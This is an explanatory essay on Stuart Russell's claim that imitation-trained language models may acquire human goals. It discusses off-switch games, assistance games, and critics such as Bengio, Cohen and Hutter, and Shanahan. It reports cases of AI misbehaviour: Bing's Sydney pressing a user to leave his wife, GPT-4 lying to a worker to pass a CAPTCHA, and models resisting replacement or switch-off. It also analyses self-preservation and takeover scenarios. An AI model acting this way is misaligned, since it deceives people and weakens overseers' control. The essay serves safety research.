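# Stuart Russell's argument that imitating humans may give language models human-like goals

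## How language models are trained, and Russell's earlier critique of AI objectives

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig and has long criticized how his field gives machines their objectives. Since 2023 he has argued that language models may acquire human-like goals because they learn to imitate what people write, and that nobody can yet tell which ones.

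A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov began the study of such models in 1913. Russell explained them to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, starting with the simplest kind, the bigram model. It counts how often each pair of words occurs, so after "happy" it gives "birthday" a high probability and "under" a very low one. The text it generates hardly looks like English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces passably grammatical but incoherent text. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot Russell gave as his example, used roughly the preceding 3,000 words, and its output stayed coherent across whole arguments and computer programs.

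Counting does not work at that length, since almost no sequence of 3,000 words ever occurs twice. Developers therefore replace the table of counts with a neural network, in effect a very large circuit with adjustable numbers called parameters. ChatGPT has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, developers run the network over several hundred billion words of mostly human-written text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write text, the model picks a word according to its prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again.

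After pre-training, a network continues documents, and it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training makes it usable, and Russell described two stages of it. In supervised fine-tuning, paid workers hold many thousands of conversations in pairs, with one playing the user and the other impersonating a polite and helpful machine, and the model trains on the transcripts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers on qualities such as accuracy and politeness. The system derives a measure of quality from the rankings, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Russell, this made racist remarks and help with weapons rarer but did not eliminate them.

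Models of 2026 get far more reinforcement learning than that. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a third method. The reward depends on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. He compares the resources that complete post-training now requires with those of pre-training in early 2023. All major general-purpose models go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. For one family of models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 17% of all computation, or 1.4 million hours of processor time. The best share may be higher for larger projects. In the small-scale experiments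 of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), it rose from about 20% to about 28% as total computation grew.

The shift to rewarding correct answers matters to Russell's argument because the reward reinforces whatever words led to the answer, whether or not a person would have written them. Current models are less purely imitators than the ChatGPT he discussed in his testimony, although they are still pre-trained on human text first.

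### Why next-word prediction counts as imitation

Imitation learning trains a system to act as another agent did in the same situation. Each training example pairs a situation with what the agent did in it. To teach a car to drive this way, engineers would record what human drivers saw and how they turned the wheel, then train a network to produce the same turn from the same view. They would not tell the network where the drivers were going or score the journey.

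Russell treats language-model training as a special case of imitation learning. Each word a person writes is a decision to use that word in that context, so the text so far is the situation and the next word is the choice. A single page records hundreds of these decisions. Supervised fine-tuning also fits the definition, with the paid workers as the agents to copy. Reinforcement learning does not, because the system tries things out and a score determines which behaviors it keeps. This description of the training data is hard to dispute, but Russell's critics disagree with him about whether a system that copies the decisions also acquires the purposes behind them.

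### The standard model and King Midas

*If We Succeed* (2022), an essay Russell published some months before ChatGPT appeared, criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. The objective is checkmate for a chess program, a destination for a navigation app, and a reward function for a reinforcement learner. Control theory, statistics and economics follow the same model, with costs to minimise or welfare to maximise.

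Giving a machine an objective to pursue does little harm when the machine only plays chess. In the real world, Russell argues, nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want, and a machine that pursues an incomplete objective has no reason to protect whatever its designers left out. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. His argument depends only on the system being capable and people being imperfect at specifying their preferences, not on the machine becoming conscious or spontaneously rebelling. He concludes that this standard model of AI is a mistake, despite its successes.

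He calls the resulting failure the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, including, as it turned out, his food and his family. The machine achieves exactly the objective it was given, but the objective was wrong. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the label to poorly thought-out prompts, which puts the error with the user instead of the designer.

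Russell's usual real-world example is the recommender system, the algorithm that selects what a person sees next on a social media platform. Companies train these systems to maximise clicks or time spent. A system can get more clicks by learning what a user likes or by changing the user. A person whose tastes have become more extreme is probably easier to predict, which makes it easier to select things they will click on. The goal of maximising clicks over the long run does not favour the first method over the second. Observations like one in a 2020 Quanta Magazine profile of Russell made this plausible. A researcher reported that YouTube led her from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons, and from campaign rallies to white supremacist rants.

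That is an anecdote, and in his testimony Russell based the point on theoretical analysis and simulations. He told the senators that outsiders cannot run the large experiments that would settle the question, because the companies do not give them access. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but how much of actual political polarisation the mechanism explains is unknown.

### Assistance games and the off switch

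A recommender system can do little to stop its owners from retraining it, but a more capable machine with a fixed objective might resist being retrained or switched off, since it could achieve almost nothing once it was off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposes instead a machine with no fixed objective, whose task is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do.

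An assistance game formalizes this idea. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine begins with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes the person's choices, commands and corrections. Because the person knows the machine is learning, she can also act to teach it.

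*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a very small game of this type to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the machine estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the person's decision, a well-informed person allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore waits, even though the action would do good on average, because the person's veto prevents an average loss of 2.

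Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. Write U for the value of the action. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

min { E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) },

which in the example is the smaller of 6 and 2. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both cases.

All this assumes that the person judges correctly. Let her instead make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever case obtains. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8e, which falls below 4 once she errs more than a quarter of the time. How much error the arrangement can bear depends heavily on how sure the machine is:

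| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 9.25 | 9.5 | about 2.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row the machine is certain, so it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge and loses by waiting for an imperfect one. These figures depend on the machine's beliefs, so they are the same even if the machine is wrong.

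Sometimes bypassing the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for the trade-off when the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track the action's real value. The second is the value that would be lost if she overruled the machine at random. But designers cannot simply increase the machine's uncertainty, because a machine with no idea what anyone wants is useless. The model also assumes that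 the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If there were another, the machine might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

A further assumption, that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, matters more for advanced systems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new, where it fails harmlessly; new code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for her decision, they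 can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, they average 1.75. The person is perfectly rational, yet the best policy still bypasses her half the time. This seriously limits the original result, because an off switch matters most for machines that know much more than their users.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper from Russell's university with Russell among its authors, scaled one up to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps to build a house without having seen the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, against fewer than twenty possible goals in earlier work. With the assistant's help a simulated builder needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and finished more of the house, and human players rated the assistant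 nearly as helpful as an expert human one. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the method as a replacement for RLHF, which rewards answers that people approve of and so can reward deceiving them. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the person actually wants. (Russell's testimony treats RLHF as a special case of assistance games, while conceding that the technology is far from ready to serve as a legal requirement.)

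Language-model agents are a newer application. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that compares the expected value of asking a question with that of acting. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased.

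### The October 2026 interview

Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The week before, OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said.

Russell's point was narrower than the headline, which sounds like despair about AI safety. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that a machine in perfect alignment with people, one that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, is unattainable. He said that he had first used the term alignment for this purpose in 2014 and now regretted it, and he rejected the idea of alignment as a one-off process after which people can leave the system to run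 on its own. In an earlier talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he similarly said that aligning the machine and then letting it go is "never going to happen in practice". One reason he gave is that people have never faced many of the choices a powerful machine might make, and do not know their own preferences about them.

On this view, some uncertainty about human preferences will always remain, and a good design makes use of it. The off-switch game suggests why Russell would distrust a machine built to treat its knowledge of human preferences as complete. Such a machine has nothing to gain by waiting for an answer. InternetUA reports that in the same interview he criticised a proposal from the leadership of the AI company Anthropic to slow down development. He wants governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

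## Russell's argument, step by step

Russell gave the fullest version of the argument in his Senate testimony of July 2023. He did not number his premises, but there are six:

1. Each word a person writes is a decision, and a language model learns to imitate those decisions.
2. People's larger goals guide the decisions. A writer may want to persuade readers, hold their attention and so keep a job as a journalist, win high office, sell a product, or convince someone to marry.
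3. A system that imitates the decisions will probably learn matching goal-seeking modes, ways of writing that each serve one goal.
4. Something in the conversation switches a mode on, and the model then tends to choose its words so as to achieve that goal.
5. The modes need not be consistent, because the training text comes from millions of people with perhaps thousands of purposes. A model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.
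6. Nobody can find out which goals a model has acquired, or what methods it uses to achieve them, because nobody understands its internal workings.

If all this holds, a model may be pursuing human goals on its own behalf. Russell thinks it may be fine for a model to pursue such goals on behalf of people. But almost any personal goal, from finding a spouse to becoming rich and powerful, would be a problem if a machine had it for itself.

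The first two premises need little defence, and the argument depends mostly on the third. Russell supports it by comparison with multilingual models, which are trained on a mix of languages yet learn a separate mode for each and continue French with French. So a model can sort mixed text by the kind of writer who produced it instead of blending it into an average. The comparison does less to justify the word "seeking". A model in its French mode produces French, but it does nothing to bring about more French in the world. A selling mode would have to do more than produce sales talk to count as seeking a sale.

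In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) gave a shorter argument for the same premise. He appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. If a goal-driven system produced the data, he said, a model trained to imitate it will probably come to contain something that resembles that system. On this view, one goal can account for thousands of word choices, so finding that goal would help a network predict them all.

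This is a good reason to expect goals to appear somewhere in the network, but it doesn't settle what form they take. The data came from millions of people who wanted different things, and the simplest mechanism that reproduces all their writing may be a general model of writers, with the writer's goal as one of its settings. (Some researchers conclude that a language model only ever plays characters.) Training also adjusts parameters gradually, which doesn't guarantee that it finds the simplest mechanism. Russell described a case where it apparently had not. Chess players want to win, and the training text contains many of their games, but the model had learned what players do without learning enough about what makes a move good. He told CNN in May 2023 that a language model may play sensibly until about move 18, when the game no longer resembles anything in its data, and then produce a move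 that makes no sense.

### Representing a goal and pursuing it

An illustration that is not Russell's shows how far the pressure of training goes. Suppose the training text includes a large set of letters to a legislator. Half support a policy and half oppose it, and each letter ends by urging her to "support" or to "oppose" the bill. Training penalises a model according to the probability p that it gave to the word that actually came next, and the penalty in bits is −log₂ p. A model that ignores the rest of the letter gives each of the two words a probability of one half, which costs it 1 bit. Another model infers the writer's aim from the earlier paragraphs, is right 95% of the time, and gives the matching word a probability of 0.95. That costs 0.074 bit when it is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, so on average

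0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bit.

Inferring the writer's aim saves about 0.71 bit on this word, and more wherever else the aim affects the letter's wording. Training will therefore favour circuits that represent what the writer wants. Russell's argument requires at least this claim, which seems secure.

But a clerk who sorts letters about a bill into two piles also represents what each writer wants, and the clerk may not care about the bill. A model that treats the aim as a fact about the writer gets the same score as one that has adopted the aim. In some cases, training even penalises the model that has adopted it. Suppose supporters of the bill choose the more persuasive of two arguments only 60% of the time. A model that copies them assigns the arguments probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model with the goal of getting the bill passed might assign the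 persuasive argument 0.95, for an average loss of 1.77 bits. Pre-training therefore favours pursuing goals about as well as people do and reproducing their mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores the result, so it doesn't penalise a model for pursuing a goal more effectively than people do.

How much this matters depends on what one means by a goal. If a goal is simply an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about across varied situations, whether or not the system is conscious, then a faithful copy of a persuasive writer already has something close to one, because its letters persuade people. A system that merely predicts letters behaves differently from one that is trying to win support for a bill only when the situation changes, for instance when the reader objects or asks to talk about something else. The system that merely predicts has no reason to steer back to the bill. In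 his 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell made the stronger claim that an active goal leads the model to choose words that further it, not just words that are plausible in context. His evidence was a conversation in which a chatbot kept steering back to the same subject.

### Sydney

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, published a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, ran on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-4. During the conversation it declared its love for Roose. "I don't need to know your name, because I know your soul," it wrote. It went on for pages about why he should leave his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject to programming languages and buying a garden rake, Sydney gave him advice on rakes and then went back to declaring its love.

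Microsoft responded by limiting every conversation to five prompts, after which the system wiped the chatbot's memory of the exchange. Russell called this response panicked.

Russell told the senators that something Roose wrote appeared to have activated a "marry me" goal. People write to each other with that goal, in chat rooms and elsewhere, so a model could have learned it from them. In his account, once the goal was active, Sydney chose its words to serve it and returned to it after every interruption. In the World Economic Forum interview, he granted that other explanations were possible but thought this was the natural one.

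Another explanation fits nearly as well. A language model's own earlier output becomes part of the text it has to continue. After several declarations of love, the most likely continuation is another declaration, and each new one makes the next more likely. The passages Russell quoted look a lot like this kind of repetition, with short sentences that follow a single pattern with small changes. Somebody who was trying to win Roose over would presumably have tried something else once it was clear that he wanted to talk about rakes. But the chatbot did address the obstacle that Roose was married. It wrote, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse," and gave reasons. That is at least the beginning of an adapted strategy, although romantic fiction contains plenty of similar lines to copy.

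The user's questions also influenced Sydney's answers. *Safe AI*, Russell's slides for a May 2023 talk, shows an exchange in which the user asks Sydney what destructive acts might, hypothetically, fulfil its "shadow self", and assures it that answering breaks no rules. The reply lists deleting all of Bing's data, hacking other websites, running fake accounts, and manipulating users into illegal or dangerous acts. This is almost worthless as evidence of what the system would do if left alone, because the user asked for destructive acts and told it that describing them was allowed.

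A single transcript would be weak evidence even without leading questions. Roose's conversation became famous because it was strange, and nobody can tell from it how often Sydney behaved this way. To show that a system has a goal, researchers would have to run it repeatedly with varied wording and find that its choices lead to the same outcome from many different starting points. Microsoft's remedy does not decide between the explanations either, because wiping the memory would remove both whatever had switched the mode on and the accumulated declarations.

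Russell's other example from 2023 has a different weakness. He told the World Economic Forum that GPT-4, facing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep machines out of a website), worked out that it could pay a person to solve it, and told the worker a false story about a visual impairment. Russell called this deliberate deception. The lie is alarming, but people had given GPT-4 the task of getting past the puzzle, so it is weak evidence about goals the model might have picked up by imitation.

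On his slides, Russell asked whether language models create internal goals in order to imitate people better, and gave Microsoft's answer as "We have no idea". Sébastien Bubeck was the first author of the company's study of GPT-4, for which a team spent months testing the model and reported "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Few people knew the model better than that team in early 2023, so the answer supports the sixth premise, that nobody can tell which goals a model has. It doesn't support the third, because people who have no idea whether a system has goals have no evidence that it does. The answer may also be out of date, because researchers have since developed better methods for looking inside models.

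### Indexical and common goals

In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell says that whether it would be good for language models to acquire human goals depends on the type of goal, so a model could want what people want and still not be aligned.

Some goals are common, meaning that everyone who holds them is satisfied once they are achieved, whoever does the work. Painting a wall and mitigating climate change are examples. Other goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, Russell wants to drink coffee in the morning. A robot that learns this should make him a cup, because he gains nothing if the robot drinks one. Ruling the universe is also an indexical goal, and it matters a great deal to everyone else whether Russell or the robot achieves it.

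A system that imitates people can easily end up with their goals as its own. If it copies the behaviour of someone who says "I want coffee", it learns to say "I want coffee", and the "I" now refers to the system. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what a person wants from what she does, would instead learn that this person likes coffee, which leaves open what the system should do about it. Russell's own proposal, the assistance game, builds on this method.

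Russell thinks that indexical goals become "arbitrarily bad" as systems become more capable, presumably because the machine competes with people. A machine that pursues power for itself does people little harm if it is bad at getting it. If it is better at getting power than they are, it gains power at their expense, and its goal sets no limit on how much it takes. A more capable machine with a common goal, such as painting a wall, would seemingly just achieve that goal faster.

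Yet on his slides Russell calls the pursuit of common goals "also potentially very bad", with painting the wall and mitigating climate change as the examples. His 2024 talk suggests why, with the example of an AI that sets out to prevent climate change and does so by eliminating its cause, the human race. People who want a stable climate also want to stay alive, and they balance the two goals without having to say so. A machine that acquired only the first goal by imitation would repeat the King Midas problem, although nobody would have chosen the goal for it. The label "common" can also mislead, because such a goal satisfies only those who share it. If a bill is defeated, everyone who wrote against it is satisfied no matter who defeated it, but its supporters are not.

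Many human goals fall between these cases. Someone who wants readers to accept their opinion cares partly about the opinion and partly about being the one who was right. Russell's argument requires only that people have many indexical goals and that their writing reflects them, and both claims are hard to deny.

### Worse than a misspecified objective

In his testimony, Russell described the King Midas problem and then said that the situation with language models is worse because "we don't even know what their objectives are". When engineers write down an objective, such as maximising clicks in a recommender system, they can work out how the system might misbehave, look for signs of it and change the formula. Goals acquired by imitation have no formula to read or correct, and a goal that only certain conversations activate may never show up in testing.

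It is convincing that unknown goals are harder to diagnose than a wrongly specified objective, but it does not follow that they do more damage. A single wrong objective that a capable system pursues constantly could be far more dangerous than many half-formed modes that come and go with the conversation. Current models can have both problems, since their training combines imitation with scores that people specify.

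Post-training is supposed to suppress whatever bad behaviour imitation has produced. Russell called the available methods "highly porous" and said that, if they were nuclear engineering, they would leak radioactivity all the time and explode frequently. These methods are RLHF and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which the model ranks and criticises its own answers according to written principles. In interviews he compared such training to saying "bad dog" and hoping that the dog improves. By his account, OpenAI proudly announced that its new model misbehaved 29% less often than the previous one, which still left most of the misbehaviour. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he added that anyone can easily remove this training from a model whose parameters are public.

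The leaks follow from the sixth premise. Trainers who cannot see a goal can only reward or penalise the text it leads to, and only in the situations they think to try. If no rater ever triggers a particular mode, the ratings give no direct information about it. They may still help if the training generalises, and the falling rates of misbehaviour suggest it does to some extent. Russell did not think that was enough. He told the senators that he saw no obvious way to fix the problems of imitation without giving up on language models in their present form as a route to general-purpose AI, and that this was unlikely to happen soon because billions of dollars were going into them every month.

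### Doubts about planning in the same testimony

Russell nevertheless doubted that the models of 2023 could pursue any goal very far. He suspected that ChatGPT answered questions without consulting a coherent internal model of the world. It had answered that an elephant is bigger than a cat and, immediately afterwards, that neither is bigger than the other. He admitted that such evidence was anecdotal. He also pointed out that the models had no memory beyond their input text and passed it through a fixed number of circuit layers before producing output, so they could not deliberate for long and had trouble making complex plans. He told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue" and thought misuse by people was much more feasible.

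These doubts are hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. A system can choose words to achieve a goal only if it has some idea of how they will affect the reader, which is part of a model of the world. Without that, a chatbot could reproduce a persuader's habits but could not adjust them to a reader who resisted. Russell could reply that a system may acquire a goal before it has the means to pursue it, and that those means were being developed. He pointed to Auto-GPT, which turned GPT-4 into a program that could carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person, and to Google's efforts to combine language models with reinforcement learning. He was right that the means were coming. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents built on them work for hours unattended, so the limits he listed give little reassurance about the systems of 2026.

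### From "may" to "going to"

Russell has stated the conclusion with widely varying confidence. In April 2023, according to Business Today's *'We haven't the faintest idea'*, he was still asking whether these systems learn internal goal structures of their own. In May he told CNN that nobody knows, but also that an entity with goals similar to ours is "the natural place you're going to end up". In his July testimony he said more cautiously that models "may be forming their own objectives". In his December statement to the Senate forum, he said "one expects" imitation to give them human-like objectives, though nobody can determine what those are or when something might activate them. In his July 2024 talk he said flatly, "you're going to get goals inside the large language models". He added that these would be the goals humans have and that the models would pursue them on their own account.

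The occasion explains some of this, since people speak more freely in talks than in written evidence to a legislature, and the CNN interview was already bolder than the testimony two months later. Still, the overall trend toward bolder wording is clear, and new evidence does not seem to explain it. In 2024 Russell appealed to Occam's razor and again cited his example of the chatbot that wanted to get married. Those are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but "may" or perhaps "one expects" fits their strength better than "you're going to".

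In November 2026, Russell applied the argument to survival. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports that he said at the newspaper's summit in New Delhi that AI systems could learn self-preservation from human-produced data and take "pre-emptive" action against people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said the instinct would give AI systems a reason to do so if they faced a general threat. The second headline describes AI as already acquiring the instinct, while the first report uses the more cautious "could".

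Russell had warned about self-preservation for years, but on different grounds. In his older argument about fetching the coffee, a machine protects itself only as a means to a fixed objective. In the new argument, it needs no other objective. People try to stay alive, their writing often reflects this, and a model that imitates them may come to do the same. The two arguments imply different behaviour. A machine that resists being switched off only to finish its task should stop resisting when the task is done or another machine can take over, whereas one that had copied the human attitude to death would go on resisting.

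## Where other researchers agree and disagree

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has reached nearly the same conclusion as Russell. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that people are agents and not always benign. They expect a model trained on human text to learn malicious behaviour and "the full range of human goals" along with language and reasoning. Self-preservation and power-seeking worry them most, because both help with almost any other goal.

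Some researchers accept Russell's account of how imitation leads to goals and explain how a conversation activates a goal, a step he left vague. They treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of person is writing. The model may infer that such a person would have a certain goal, even one the prompt never mentions, and then produce text that advances it. A long prompt can pick out a very specific type of person, who may not be kind. Because developers cannot foresee every prompt, they cannot foresee everyone the model may imitate.

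Even a language model that predicted human text perfectly would make some false statements when told to make only true ones, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains why people write what they write instead of imitating them. It would estimate how likely a claim is to be true and would have no goals of its own. In Russell's assistance game, by contrast, the machine still acts for people but is uncertain about what they want.

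Bengio was more tentative in early 2026. He said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that models trained to imitate people "acquire a lot of human drives", including the wish not to die, and offered this as one possible reason why models in experiments resist being replaced. The other was the older argument that a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, which Russell illustrates with a robot sent to fetch coffee.

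That caution is right, and it also applies to the 2025 paper. Bengio and colleagues clarify the mechanism in Russell's argument, but they do not explain why a model that represents a writer's goal would also adopt it. They also give no new evidence for this premise, which is the weakest in his argument.

### Would a good imitator be dangerous?

Michael Cohen, the second author of Bengio's paper, has also argued that imitation is comparatively safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so this outcome becomes less likely as training works better.

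They also rebut six arguments that an imitator would cause extinction anyway. In one of these, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that a model must contain something that can plan in order to imitate a person who is planning. That planner might discover that taking control of people is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter give two answers. First, people plan a bit lazily, so a model that imitates them doesn't need a planner that would seize the world's resources just to be sure of success. Second, a planner only produces a plan, given a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and use a bank account. The planner works out which keystrokes would achieve the goal, but no emails are sent and no money moves, because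 the rest of the network uses the plan only to predict what a person would do. To act for itself, the planner would need a different list of actions, such as writing values into the memory of the computer it runs on, and predicting people never requires a plan made of such actions.

This is a good answer for a model that only predicts text, but it is weaker for an agent whose words operate an email program, because the plan is then carried out. If the imitation is good, though, the plan will still be roughly the one a person would have made.

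Another of the six arguments appeals to simplicity, as Russell did in his 2024 talk. Doing something optimally may be a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to account for all of its training data, and that it would be cumbersome to suppose that people act like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else. Their reply is a reason to doubt that an imitator would be inhumanly efficient, but it doesn't count against an imitator having human goals and pursuing them as a human would.

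Russell's argument is not among the six, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is compatible with it. People want money, spouses and high office for themselves, and this has not caused human extinction. A model that wanted the same things for itself, and pursued them as people do, could defraud or blackmail its users and still be a good imitation. Cohen and Hutter accept that models can learn to imitate human decisions, and they do not deny that models may acquire human goals as well, only that the result would be extinction.

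One weakness in their appeal to history is that nobody has ever had the chance to control everyone. People in the historical record had only ordinary powers, and a faithful copy of a person might act differently with extraordinary ones. The claim that few people would accept extinction is more convincing, but permanent rule by one machine would be a catastrophe even if everyone lived.

Bengio and colleagues explain how an imitator could acquire such powers. It learns from almost everything people have written, so it can plan with more knowledge than any one person has. It can write its own software tools and run fast searches like those that made AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, stronger than any human player. Millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can talk. A system that acts to preserve its goals also has a reason to copy itself, and they think copying alone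 might be enough to take an imitator past human ability. On this view, ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous in a machine with these abilities.

Running many copies of one model raises a further problem that neither paper discusses. If one employee in ten thousand would steal given the chance, a firm with ten thousand employees can expect one thief. But ten thousand copies of one model don't behave independently, so a situation that leads one copy to steal may lead all of them to steal.

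Today's models do more than imitate. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model. They conclude that the penalty cannot be relied on to control an advanced agent when the predictive model is Bayesian, meaning it weighs every explanation of its data by how probable it is.

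A small calculation, which is not theirs, suggests why. If an agent always takes an action that the imitator would take with probability q, the usual penalty is log₂(1/q) bits. For a one-in-a-thousand action, that is about 10 bits, which a large enough reward outweighs. An imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately has to give some probability to strange actions in strange situations, so the penalty for those actions is never large enough to rule them out. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about imitation, their reassurance does not extend to models that have also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

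### Goals that belong to a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, interpret conversations like Sydney's differently. They argue that the love triangle is a familiar plot, so a chatbot with a suitable prompt will play the rejected lover. With another prompt it will play the rogue AI of science fiction. The character appears to want things, but in their view the underlying model has no goals, "not even simulated versions".

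They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. They think a model similarly keeps open a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

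Shanahan and colleagues reject the claim that the model itself acquires the goals. They see what Russell calls a "marry me" goal as part of a role the model plays. Their view is compatible with most of Russell's premises, and a large cast of characters would have the kind of inconsistent purposes he describes.

Researchers could try to distinguish the two readings by returning to an early point in a conversation like Roose's and regenerating the reply a hundred times, although none of these authors proposes this test. If a goal were already active, the replies should pursue the same end with different tactics. If several characters were still possible, many replies should drop the romance. After pages of declarations, the replies should continue the romance under either reading.

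Role-play also complicates the idea that a model could copy the human wish to survive. People broadly agree on what it means for a person to die, but it is less clear what survival would mean for a chatbot. If it played a character who fears death, it might try to protect the servers it runs on, every copy now talking to users, this one conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. Russell's example of the machine that learns to say "I want coffee" assumes that "I" refers to the system, but it could refer to any of several systems.

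Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between playing a role and having a goal matters much less once a character can use tools. Someone who has sent real money to a swindler gets little comfort from learning that the swindler was only a chatbot playing a role. The researchers also think that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. Such an agent has a goal for as long as it plays the role, if judged by the effects of its choices.

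Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the model still matters for fixing the problem, because a character's goal might disappear when the character changes, whereas the model's own goal could persist through every character it plays. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discussed models straight after pre-training, and they acknowledged that reinforcement learning might make the distinction between the model and its characters less clear.

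In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extend the account to post-training. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to represent what David wants. It can then use the same machinery to represent what the Assistant wants. They expect training to adapt this machinery instead of building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into different kinds of limb.

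They are unsure how completely this explains the behaviour of AI assistants and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is neutral, like an operating system, and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own, which the Assistant character hides. In between, a simple mechanism they call a router chooses which character to play.

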